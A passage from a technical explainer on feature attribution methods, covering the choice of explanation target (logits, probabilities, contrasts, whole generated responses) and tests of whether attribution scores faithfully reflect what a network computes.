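Models can have a similar problem without any tampering. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), the logit of the target token in GPT-2 is around −100. Relevance scores for that logit would mostly explain an offset that softmax cancels out. The paper instead subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary or, where there is a natural alternative to the target, uses the margin between the two.

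Logit gradients often highlight the right object, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also measures how typical an image is of its class. If exp(z_c) is proportional to the density of images in class c, and all classes are equally common, softmax is Bayes' rule. The gradient of a logit then shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. These may differ from the changes that would separate it from other classes.

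They tested this by training image classifiers whose implied densities matched the real images more closely in some cases and less closely in others. The gradient maps were more structured and more useful as explanations when the match was closer, and less so when it was worse. The closer match also lowered accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% in the main experiment.

### Weighted contrast

A margin compares the target class with only one foil. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare it with all the others at once. If φ_c is a unit's score for the logit of class c, its weighted contrast for the target class t is

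φ_t − Σ α_s · φ_s, summed over every class s other than t,

where α_s = exp(z_s) / Σ exp(z_k), and this sum also leaves out t. The weights sum to 1, and the strongest rivals get most of the weight.

Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. For the most likely class, the weights of the other two are 0.8 and 0.2. A unit that scores 5, 5 and 0 for the three logits has a weighted contrast of 5 − 0.8·5 − 0.2·0 = 1. Mean contrast, which subtracts the average of the other classes' scores, would give 2.5. Max contrast, which subtracts only the score for the second most likely class, would give 0.

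Wang and Wang found that mean contrast hardly changed the original heatmaps when the classifier had 200 classes. Max contrast made the heatmaps for the two most likely classes exact opposites and did not account for the third most likely class. In one photograph, the bird's head supported the third most likely species, the shiny cowbird, more than the most likely one, the groove-billed ani. Weighted contrast showed this, but max contrast did not.

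Weighted contrast is closely related to the gradient of the probability. The slopes of softmax are

∂p_t/∂z_t = p_t(1 − p_t) and ∂p_t/∂z_s = −p_t·p_s for every other class s.

By the chain rule, the slope of the probability with respect to a unit x is

∂p_t/∂x = p_t(1 − p_t) · ∂z_t/∂x − Σ p_t·p_s · ∂z_s/∂x.

The other classes share the remaining probability, 1 − p_t, in proportion to exp(z_s), so p_s = (1 − p_t) · α_s. Substituting this gives

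∂p_t/∂x = p_t(1 − p_t) · (∂z_t/∂x − Σ α_s · ∂z_s/∂x).

The expression in brackets is the weighted contrast of the gradients, so a single backward pass from the probability takes every class into account. The factor in front is the same for every unit, so it doesn't affect their ranking. For the log-probability the factor is 1 − p_t, and for the log-odds it is 1.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM heatmaps. It also explains why Grad-CAM heatmaps for probabilities and log-probabilities looked almost identical in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023).

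Integrated gradients can rank the units differently for the logit, the log-probability and the probability, because the factor and the weights change along the line from the baseline. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the difference on 120 questions to a language model, keeping the generated token the same and changing only the target. The rankings of prompt tokens correlated at 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Numerical error may account for part of the disagreement. In a related test on 60 of these questions, the sum of the scores typically differed from the change in the logit by 47%, even with 200 integration steps.

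When weighted contrast uses gradients at the actual input, it gives almost no weight to a rival class that is far behind, even if removing a unit would put that class ahead. In the three-class version of the running example, the logits are 20, 18 and 10, so b gets 99.97% of the weight. Gradient×input scores x2 at 36 for both a and b, so the weighted contrast for x2 is only about 0.01. But without x2 the logits would be 2, 0 and 10, and the probability of a would fall from 0.88 to 0.0003. Shapley values for the probability reflect this drop, giving x1 and x2 about 0.44 each.

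### The test on bird photographs

Wang and Wang tested weighted contrast on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They used only photographs where the model gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. For each of the two most likely species, they kept the regions with positive Grad-CAM scores, blurred the rest, and measured that species' share of the pair's combined probability. If the kept regions distinguish that species from the other, blurring the rest should raise its share. The second species' share rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with logits and to 0.776 with weighted contrast.

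Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and made sure that both methods blurred the same number of pixels. They obtained similar results:

| Species | Original photograph | Positive regions, logit | Positive regions, contrast | Negative regions, logit | Negative regions, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
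| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The last two columns show the species' share when only the regions that supposedly count against it are kept. This share should fall. For the second species, it rose from 0.288 to 0.402 with logits but fell to 0.199 with weighted contrast.

Eriksson and colleagues also found several errors in the original paper. For a separate experiment on altering pixels, the paper listed the largest allowed change as 0.001, but Wang and Wang had actually used 0.003. The formulas for that experiment limited the changes and numbered the steps incorrectly, and a bird in the first figure had the wrong label. The reproduced heatmaps also had much larger negative regions than the originals. These problems made the work harder to repeat, but they don't undermine the main result on CUB-200.

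A more serious concern is that the test measures probabilities, which favors a method that explains probabilities. Eriksson and colleagues say the outcome is expected for this reason. The experiment shows that logits and contrasts select different regions and that contrasts are better for finding what separates two similar species, but not that contrasts are better for every purpose.

The advantage also nearly disappeared when one species dominated. In photographs where the second species had a probability below 0.1, the most likely species had an average share of 0.985 at first. Keeping its positive regions left the share at 0.981 with logits and 0.979 with weighted contrast. Weighted contrast was still somewhat better at finding regions that counted against the species, with a share of 0.351 compared with 0.442 for logits.

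Changing the target also doesn't help much if the attribution method is unsuitable. Most of the Grad-CAM maps that Eriksson and colleagues produced for an image transformer seemed unrelated to the image, although a method based on attention weights worked better. Contrasting classes also reveals little with rules such as the z⁺-rule, because their maps hardly depend on the class.

### When the probability is close to 1

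The main argument for logits is that probabilities saturate. The gradient of the probability p_t is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by p_t(1 − p_t), which approaches 0 as the model becomes more confident. At a probability of 0.999, this factor is about a thousandth. Confident predictions therefore contribute very little when scores are averaged over many inputs.

A factor common to all units shouldn't affect the heatmap of a single image, but it can because computers have limited precision. In one of Cai's examples, the image classifier ResNet-18 recognizes an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when the target was the logit, but not when it was the probability. *GAUGE* (2026), which scores pieces of evidence in a classifier that combines several kinds of data, also uses the logit to avoid saturation.

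Logits failed in another of Cai's examples, a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. When the target was the logit for "tiger cat", Grad-CAM also highlighted the dog. Cai therefore proposes using the sum of the logit and the log-probability as the target. This worked in both examples, but the sum includes a raw logit, so adding the same function to every logit still changes the heatmap.

The log-odds avoid both problems. Their gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows in work on tracing predictions back to training data. Any function added to every logit cancels. To avoid rounding errors, one can compute them directly from the logits as

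z_t − ln Σ exp(z_s), summed over every class s other than t.

With three or more classes, however, this logarithm of a sum can create joint effects that none of the logits contain. The margin between two classes is one logit minus another, so any joint effect in it must already be in at least one of those logits.

Lerma and Lucas generally favor explaining probabilities, but they suggest logits for methods that take the gradient only at the actual input, because saturation affects those methods more than it affects integrated gradients.

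Users may not know which output their software explains. Wang and Wang note that classifiers written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually leave out the softmax step. Tools such as Captum therefore often apply integrated gradients to the logit, even though the method's inventors meant it to explain the probability.

Explaining logits is also useful when the user isn't asking why the model chose one class over another. Wang and Wang found that explanations of logits locate objects better, while explanations of probabilities focus on differences between classes. A user checking whether a model uses the dog in an image at all wants to see the evidence that all dog breeds share, which a contrast between two breeds would remove.

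### Contrasts between concepts

A heatmap can show that a dog's head favors one breed over another, but not which features of the head matter. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) therefore scores concepts instead of pixels. The concepts are recurring patterns in the activations just before the logits, which an algorithm extracts from images of the target class. The paper uses ten concepts per class and applies integrated gradients to the margin, with the absence of all concepts as the baseline.

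One example is the beagle and the English foxhound, which the image classifier ResNet-50 often confuses. One of the ten beagle concepts had a strongly negative score, so it favored the foxhound. Another was important for the beagle logit but mattered much less for the margin. Standard concept scores, which explain one class at a time, revealed neither fact.

Each score is the concept's effect on the target logit minus its effect on the foil logit. In the running example, the scores for the margin between a and b are 8 − 6 = 2 for x1 and 12 − 12 = 0 for x2. Several beagle concepts, like x2, raised both logits, presumably because they represent features common to hounds or dogs in general. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the model confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts had clearly positive scores.

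The two effects need to be interpreted with caution, because adding the same function to every logit changes both effects but not their difference. In the running example, subtracting x1·x2² from both logits changes the two effects of x2 from 12 and 12 to 0 and 0. A concept that looks like shared evidence in one network could therefore look irrelevant in another that gives identical probabilities.

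Visser and colleagues tested the scores on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts or the concepts that mattered most for the target class alone. The advantage over the target-class concepts was clearest for concepts that favored the foil. The concepts only approximate the model's activations, so Visser and colleagues trust the order and signs of the scores more than their exact sizes. The concepts also come from images of the target class, so the explanation may miss a feature found only in foxhounds. For future work, Visser and colleagues suggest using one set of concepts for all classes.

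The concepts also have no joint effects on the margin, because a ResNet computes the logits from these activations using only averaging and a weighted sum. Any interactions between parts of the image occur in the earlier layers, where the network computes the concepts from the pixels.

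## How are several outputs or a whole generated text explained?

A margin reduces two outputs to one number, but users often care about more than two outputs. A medical model may predict a patient's age, metabolic risk and sex from the same blood sample, and a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes. An analyst can explain each output separately or look for one explanation that covers them all.

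### The Shapley axioms keep outputs apart

If a model has several outputs, f(S) and each unit's score are vectors, with one number per output. In the earlier example, the logit is x1 + x1·x2² for class a and x1·x2² for class b. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the output is (20, 18), and the Shapley values are (11, 9) for x1 and (9, 9) for x2. Scores of (11, 14) for x1 and (9, 4) for x2 would have the same total, but would move 5 of the credit for class b from x2 to x1.

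*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that the four Shapley axioms, when applied to whole output vectors, rule out such transfers. The only rule that satisfies them is the ordinary Shapley value, computed for each output separately. The proof is the same as for a single output, except that each dividend D(T) is a vector. Each member of T still gets D(T)/|T|, which splits every entry equally and moves nothing from one entry to another. These shares are added entry by entry, so a unit's score for one output depends only on that output.

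A joint score must therefore give up at least one axiom. Biccari and colleagues mention three options: requiring the scores to add up only for a weighted total of the outputs, relaxing additivity, or ranking the outputs by preference. They don't claim that joint explanations are impossible in general.

The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as an output. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) object to explaining each class's probability separately, because only the ratios between probabilities matter. They apply the Shapley value to the logarithms of these ratios and convert each unit's score back into a probability distribution. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is the margin between those classes, so this distribution summarizes a unit's scores for all the margins. If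 a third class c has a constant logit, x2's Shapley values for the logits of a, b and c are 9, 9 and 0. Its distribution gives a and b about half each and c almost nothing, which shows that x2 favors a and b equally over c.

Biccari and colleagues also trained one network on 15,931 samples to predict age, a metabolic risk score and sex from blood and clinical measurements. They compared it with three separate networks of the same design. The last column shows how closely the two approaches agreed in ranking the features by importance.

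| Output | Accuracy, joint network | Accuracy, separate networks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | R² = 0.62 | R² = 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Metabolic risk | R² = 0.81 | R² = 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Sex | 94.9% correct | 95.0% correct | 0.86 |

Training the joint network took 89 seconds, compared with 249 seconds for the other three networks combined. The experiment suggests that joint training saves time without greatly changing which features matter. It doesn't test the theorem, which holds for any model, and its scores were Deep SHAP approximations.

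### Adding scores across outputs

Separate scores are easy to combine when the target is a weighted sum of outputs. If the target is w1·f1 + w2·f2, the score of unit i is

w1·φ_i(f1) + w2·φ_i(f2).

This holds for Shapley values, integrated gradients, gradient×input and ablation. One set of scores per output is therefore enough to explain any margin. Methods that remove units need no extra runs to explain more outputs, because each run produces all of them. Gradient methods need a backward pass for each output unless the analyst combines the outputs first.

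Rescaling the scores before combining them breaks this rule. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) divide each set of integrated gradients or KernelSHAP scores by its length (the square root of the sum of the squared scores) before subtracting one set from the other. In the running example, subtracting the integrated gradients scores for logit b (6 and 12) from those for logit a (8 and 12) gives the correct 2 and 0. Rescaling them first gives about 0.11 and −0.06, so x2 seems to count against class a although it has no effect on the margin.

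The rule also fails for targets that are not weighted sums. Suppose two outputs are x1 and x2, where x1 = 3, x2 = 4 and both baselines are 0. Neither output contains an interaction. But the length of the output vector is 5 with both units present and 3 or 4 with only one, so the pair has a dividend of −2 and the Shapley values are 2 and 3. For the larger of the two outputs, the dividend is −3 and the Shapley values are 1.5 and 2.5. Probabilities create interactions in the same way. For all these targets, an analyst must apply the attribution method to the combined target itself.

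Even a correct sum can hide a unit. Let the outputs be x1 + x2 and 2·x2 − x1, with x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and baseline 0:

| | x1 | x2 | Total | Same operation on the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Second output | −3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of scores | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute scores | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Sum of squared scores | 18 | 5 | 23 | 17 |

The sum gives x1 a score of 0, which is correct for the sum of the outputs but hides x1's large effect on each output. Absolute and squared scores show this effect but lose completeness and the signs. The Local Interaction Basis has the same problem when it averages squared scores over data.

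Any such total also depends on the scale of each output. In Biccari and colleagues' joint network, the typical error was 8.3 years for age and 0.11 for the risk score. The sum of the raw attribution scores for the two outputs would mostly explain age. Rescaling the outputs first avoids this, but the analyst must then decide how much each output should count.

### Two ways to start relevance propagation

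With layer-wise relevance propagation, an analyst can explain the margin between two logits by propagating each logit separately and subtracting one result from the other. Alternatively, the analyst can subtract one logit's weights from the other's and treat the margin as one output neuron. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach.

Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, h1 and h2, each with an activation of 1. The logits are 3·h1 + h2 = 4 and h1 + 2·h2 = 3, so the margin is 2·h1 − h2 = 1. The relevance of h1 and h2 is then:

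| Rule for the last layer | Separate logits, then subtract | Margin as one output |
|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
| αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |

The 0-rule gives the same result both ways because it is equivalent to gradient×input. The αβ-rule gives different results because it ignores negative contributions, and h2's contribution becomes negative only after the analyst combines the weights.

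The two approaches can differ only at this first step. In lower layers, the share that each neuron passes down depends on the activations and weights, not on the relevance it received, so subtracting before or after makes no difference. Using the 0-rule in the last layer therefore removes the ambiguity, even with the αβ-rule in the lower layers.

### Choosing a target in generated text

A language model's response consists of many predictions, each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The log-probability of a response y to a prompt x is the sum

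ln p(y | x) = Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over the tokens y_t of the response,

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. Nguyen distinguishes three common ways to explain such a response:

| Target | Units | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Prompt and earlier response | What in the text so far led to this token? |
| One token | Prompt only | Which prompt words led to it, given the response so far? |
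| Whole response | Prompt only | Which prompt words made this response likely? |

For example, a model might translate "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" because they make an adjective likely. If the attribution method keeps those words fixed and scores only the prompt, the explanation should point to "black".

Nguyen measured the difference using the same 120 questions and language model (OLMoE) as in the comparison of logits and probabilities. When every token could receive a score, the tokens the model had already generated got 29% of the total absolute score and the question got 25%. Most of the rest went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation. Restricting the scores to the prompt changed which prompt tokens ranked highest. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and, on average, shared slightly more than half of their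 top five tokens.

If most of the score for a false statement in a summary goes to the words just before it, the source document may still have contributed by leading the model to write those words. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the document played no part.

Scoring only the prompt can also hide indirect effects. Suppose a model calculates 17·3 + 4 by first writing "51" and then "55". With "51" fixed, the 17 in the prompt may get little credit for "55", although the model needed it to reach 51. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore also accounts for how generated tokens influence one another. Another option is to explain the whole response, including the reasoning, so that the 17 gets credit for making "51" likely. Liang and colleagues allow either the whole response or a chosen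 part as the target.

### One score for the whole response

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) also explains the log-probability of the whole response. Because this is the sum of the response tokens' log-probabilities, a prompt token's Shapley value or integrated gradients score for the response is the sum of its scores for the individual response tokens. Averaging divides each sum by the length of the response, so the ranking of prompt tokens stays the same. Baniecki and colleagues, for instance, averaged relevance scores over up to 100 generated tokens. Both a sum and an average can hide the influence of a prompt word that makes one part of the response more likely and another less likely.

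Summing the log-probabilities first also saves computation, because gradient methods then need only one backward pass per step for the whole response. Pramanik and colleagues score each target token separately and then combine the results, so their computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens.

All these targets measure how likely the original wording is after a change to the prompt. If masking a word makes the model phrase the same answer differently, the log-probability may fall sharply even though the meaning hasn't changed. An alternative is to generate a new response and measure its similarity to the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* compares several such measures.

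*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) found that the choice of measure changed the ranking of prompt units, and that the size of the change differed noticeably between tasks. Explanations based on log-probability did well under all three evaluation measures. For company interfaces that don't reveal probabilities, the closest substitute was BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's embeddings.

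Complete scores are also harder to obtain for some language models. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many expert blocks, and this choice can change abruptly between the baseline and the input. Gradients do not capture these changes, which were the main cause of the 47% gap Nguyen found between the sum of the scores and the change in the logit. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the gap to 17%, but the scores then leave out any effect the prompt has on that choice.

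Diffusion language models refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing from left to right, so an analyst may also want to know which step determined a particular word. Because removing prompt tokens can't show this, Nguyen suggests altering one step and then running the remaining ones.

### Why this token and not another?

A model chooses each token from tens of thousands of alternatives, for reasons that include grammar, meaning and style. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) proposed separating these reasons by comparing the chosen token with one alternative. For "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Gradient×input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains the "-ing" form. Comparing "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and comparing it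 with "walking" highlights "stop".

Contrastive scores were tested on sentences where a known word determines the grammar, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". They generally identified this word better than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random ones. The advantage tended to be larger when the known word was farther from the predicted word.

The benefit to users was smaller. Ten graduate students gave 4,000 answers guessing which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient×input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Making ablation contrastive raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, students with contrastive explanations were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

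Tan and colleagues applied contrasts to the mistakes of small language models on four benchmarks. They looked for the first token at which a response went wrong and a replacement that would correct the response. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the replacement's by more than 1. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of the failures had a pair of tokens that met these conditions.

Input scores alone revealed a plausible cause in most usable cases on three of the benchmarks, which tested coding, following instructions and acting as an agent. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma although the prompt prohibited commas. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against this choice, but it did so only in the larger model, Qwen3-4B. Many of the mathematics errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance through the layers.

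People judged whether the scores revealed a cause, so the results depend partly on their interpretation. A contrast between two tokens suits only mistakes that begin at an identifiable word. For errors that build up over several steps, Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps.

### Models that output a representation

Some models output a representation instead of classes or text. This is a vector that other programs use to compare images or documents. Explaining each entry separately is of little use because the entries usually have no known meaning. Earlier methods instead explain how similar the representation stays to the original one when the input is altered. If they use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, the similarity is highest at the original input. The gradient there is zero, so plain gradients and gradient×input give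 every input feature a score of zero.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose what to compare the input with. The user supplies a corpus, such as pictures of dogs, and a foil, such as pictures of cats or a random sample of images. The target for an input x is

(average cosine similarity of x to the corpus) − (average cosine similarity of x to the foil).

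The similarity is a weighted sum of the entries of x's representation after dividing the representation by its length. The scores are therefore weighted sums too, but the division can create joint effects between units. Suppose the representation is (3, 4), where one unit produces the first entry and another produces the second, and the corpus representation points along the first axis. The similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the second unit leaves (3, 0) and raises the similarity to 1, although that unit had no effect on the first entry.

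Lin and colleagues tested the method by adding pixels to a blurred image in order of their scores and measuring the probability of the corpus class. With integrated gradients on bone X-rays, the average probability was 0.81 with the new target and 0.63 when the target was similarity to the original image. On ImageNet photographs, the new target raised the average from 0.36 to 0.42. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, it lowered the average slightly, from 0.40 to 0.39.

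The method needs few labeled examples. A single corpus image could work well, and using more than about 20 images changed the results little. A user can therefore ask about a class that the model never learned to label, if the corpus represents it well.

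## Do the scores reflect what the model computes?

Two methods can give different scores for the same units, baseline and target, and a trained network comes with no answer key. Researchers use the word "faithful" for at least four different properties:

- The scores satisfy axioms such as completeness.
- They predict what happens when someone removes or changes parts of the input.
- They depend on what the model learned, so they change when its weights change.
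- They find a mechanism that researchers built into the model and therefore know is there.

A method can have one of these properties and lack another. In the running example, f = x1 + x1·x2² at (2, 3) with baseline 0, integrated gradients satisfies its axioms and gives x2 a score of 12 and x1 a score of 8. Yet removing x1 lowers the output by 20, more than the 18 from removing x2.

Plausibility is separate from all four. A heatmap that covers the dog in a photograph looks right to most people, even if the model recognized the dog by its leash. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) therefore measured agreement with human annotations separately from faithfulness. They warn that unfaithful scores can give users a false sense of security by pointing to sensible features that the model doesn't use.

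### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common tests remove or add units in the order of their scores. To produce a deletion curve, the analyst starts with the full input, removes units from the highest score to the lowest, and records the target after each step. An insertion curve starts at the baseline and adds units in the same order. If the ranking is good, the target should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so the area under the deletion curve should be small and the area under the insertion curve large. Sarpong and Commey note that the test needs no human labels.

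Both curves depend only on the order of the units. In the running example, ablation and Shapley values both rank x1 first, so they get identical curves, although the ablation scores total 38 and the Shapley values total 20.

Joint effects can also make the two curves disagree. Take the function 10·x1·x2 + 6·x3, where each unit is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Ablation and gradient×input score the units 10, 10 and 6, while Shapley values and integrated gradients score them 5, 5 and 6.

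| Order of units | Output during deletion | Area | Output during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 (ablation, gradient×input) | 16, 6, 6, 0 | 20 | 0, 0, 10, 16 | 18 |
| x3, x1, x2 (Shapley values, integrated gradients) | 16, 10, 0, 0 | 18 | 0, 6, 6, 16 | 20 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 16, 6, 0, 0 | 14 | 0, 0, 6, 16 | 14 |

Shapley values do better than ablation on both curves. The last order has the best deletion curve but the worst insertion curve. It does well on deletion because x2 has no effect once x1 has been removed, so x3 should be removed next. No method that treats x1 and x2 alike can produce this order.

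Other tests compare each unit's score with the effect of removing that unit alone, as You et al. did for LRP. In this example the effects are 10, 10 and 6. Ablation scores equal these effects by definition, while the Shapley values of 5, 5 and 6 have a correlation of −1 with them. This test therefore ranks ablation above Shapley values, the reverse of the ranking from the curves.

Testing explanations by removing one unit at a time favors methods that ignore interactions, because the test can't detect them. The function 10·x1 + 10·x2 + 6·x3 − 10 has no interactions, but it gives the same output as the original function when all units are present and when any one is missing. The two functions differ only when more than one unit is missing. Without x1 and x2, the original gives 6 and the other gives −4. An explanation that reported the interaction would score no higher on this test for doing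 so. Tests that mask random subsets, such as those used to evaluate SPEX, can detect the difference.

The test result also depends on the replacement value. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, and a deletion test that paints pixels black also measures no effect for them. Part of the agreement between the scores and the test comes from using the same baseline in both. An analyst can also fit a ranking to the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes rankings directly for the area under the two curves, so the curves are no longer independent evidence that those rankings are faithful.

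### Retraining after removal

An image with half its pixels replaced with gray is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the model may have lost important evidence, or it may handle strange images badly.

One remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-scoring inputs from every training example, trains a new model on the result and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model has been trained on such images, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that this tests a different model from the one the scores explain.

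Suppose a model uses only x1, but x2 always equals x1 in the data. Correct scores rank x1 first. If an analyst removes x1 and retrains, the new model uses x2 and is just as accurate, so x1 appears unimportant. Retraining measures whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, which helps in choosing what data to collect but doesn't show what the original model used.

### Counterfactual edits

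For language models, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid strange inputs by rewriting the text. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and use a second language model, the editor, to fill the gaps with text meant to change the first model's answer. If the answer stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. With better scores, the editor should need fewer edits to change the answer.

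They first measured how natural the edited texts were for the model under study, counting a text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. For a version of Gemma-2b trained to follow instructions, replacing words with an "unknown" token made at least 97% of the texts unnatural. Deleting words made 20% to 81% unnatural, depending on which attribution method was used to select the words. The editors made 1% to 11% unnatural. For a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned for the task, no kind of replacement made more than 2.3% of the texts unnatural.

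The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked (lower is better) for the fine-tuned model, using the smallest editor and 200 texts from each dataset.

| Method | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Ablation | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient×input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
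| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

On movie reviews, the simplest method did best, and integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than random. The setup may partly explain why these two did poorly. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five integration steps, and they rescaled both methods' scores before subtracting one class's scores from another's, which can distort the contrast. On news topics the methods hardly differed, perhaps because most edits reached the 50% limit.

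The result also depends on the editor. To turn a positive review into a negative one, the editor needs gaps where it can insert an opposite opinion, so methods that find such places do better on the test. A word could be important to the original prediction and still be a poor place to insert a new opinion.

### Randomized weights

If scores describe what a model learned, they should change when the model loses everything it learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomizing networks' weights and training labels and found that some attribution maps still looked plausible.

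The weight randomization test can expose a method that ignores the weights, but passing it proves little because pure noise also passes easily, as Binder and colleagues noted in their defense of LRP. Yang and colleagues add that randomizing the weights changes the function, so it is hard to tell whether a changed map reflects the method or the new function.

Failing the test also doesn't necessarily mean that a method's scores misrepresent what the model computes. Suppose a linear model has two inputs with values of 100 and 1, and random weights of similar size. Gradient×input multiplies each weight by its input, so it almost always ranks the first input higher, whatever the weights are. Plain gradients use only the weights, so new random weights reverse their ranking about half the time. Plain gradients therefore do better on the test, even though the first input contributes more to the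 output of most such models, as gradient×input indicates.

In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, Grundy (2026) trained a network to recognize 33 types of tumor from the activity of 60,660 genes, with 93.1% accuracy. Gradient×input ranked well-known tissue markers highly, including KLK3, the gene for the protein measured in PSA tests for prostate cancer. The genes it ranked highest had 54 significant associations with known gene signatures, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with similar activity levels and none for the genes chosen by plain gradients.

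This looks like strong support for gradient×input. But rankings from an untrained network also produced significant associations that fit the tissue, as did ranking genes by their average activity. Grundy therefore replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumor type and measured the fall in the classifier's margin:

| How the ten genes were chosen | Fall in the margin, in logits |
|---|---|
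| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient×input | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradients | less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar activity | less than 1 |

The trained network's scores clearly did better than the controls, but the untrained network's scores produced about 70% of the same fall. This is probably because the most active genes in a tumor are often typical of its tissue, and gradient×input tends to give active genes higher scores even when the weights are random. The trained network's scores seem to account for a fall of about 28 logits when compared with random genes, but only 8.7 when compared with the untrained network's scores. Grundy concludes that the signatures mainly reflect the tissue a tumor came from, not processes specific to cancer.

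The marker genes also varied between networks. Their average overlap, measured as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.20 across model configurations and 0.23 across random starting weights. Two lists of ten genes with this overlap would share three or four. A single network is therefore not a reliable source of biological markers, even if the scores describe that network accurately.

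### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 regions has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will seem to respond.

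*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs similar controls. It tests the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers fed the model 300 sentences from movie reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with sentiment. Without correction, they found some significant correlations. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network itself had not been trained.

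Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but probably not the classifier's success. Random layers still pass on some information about which words a sentence contains, and the classifier can learn from it. The paper therefore recommends comparing results with those from a randomized network instead of with chance. For classifiers of this kind, the comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Partly trained networks, or networks with only one randomized block, can serve as controls for narrower claims.

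*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) uses a weaker control. It compares deletion and insertion curves for the attribution order with those for a random order on 30 series of sales figures. The attribution order was better in all five repetitions, with p-values below 0.001 for deletion and 0.01 for insertion. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a simple rule, such as ranking the most recent sales first, might also beat a random order, just as average activity did for the tumors.

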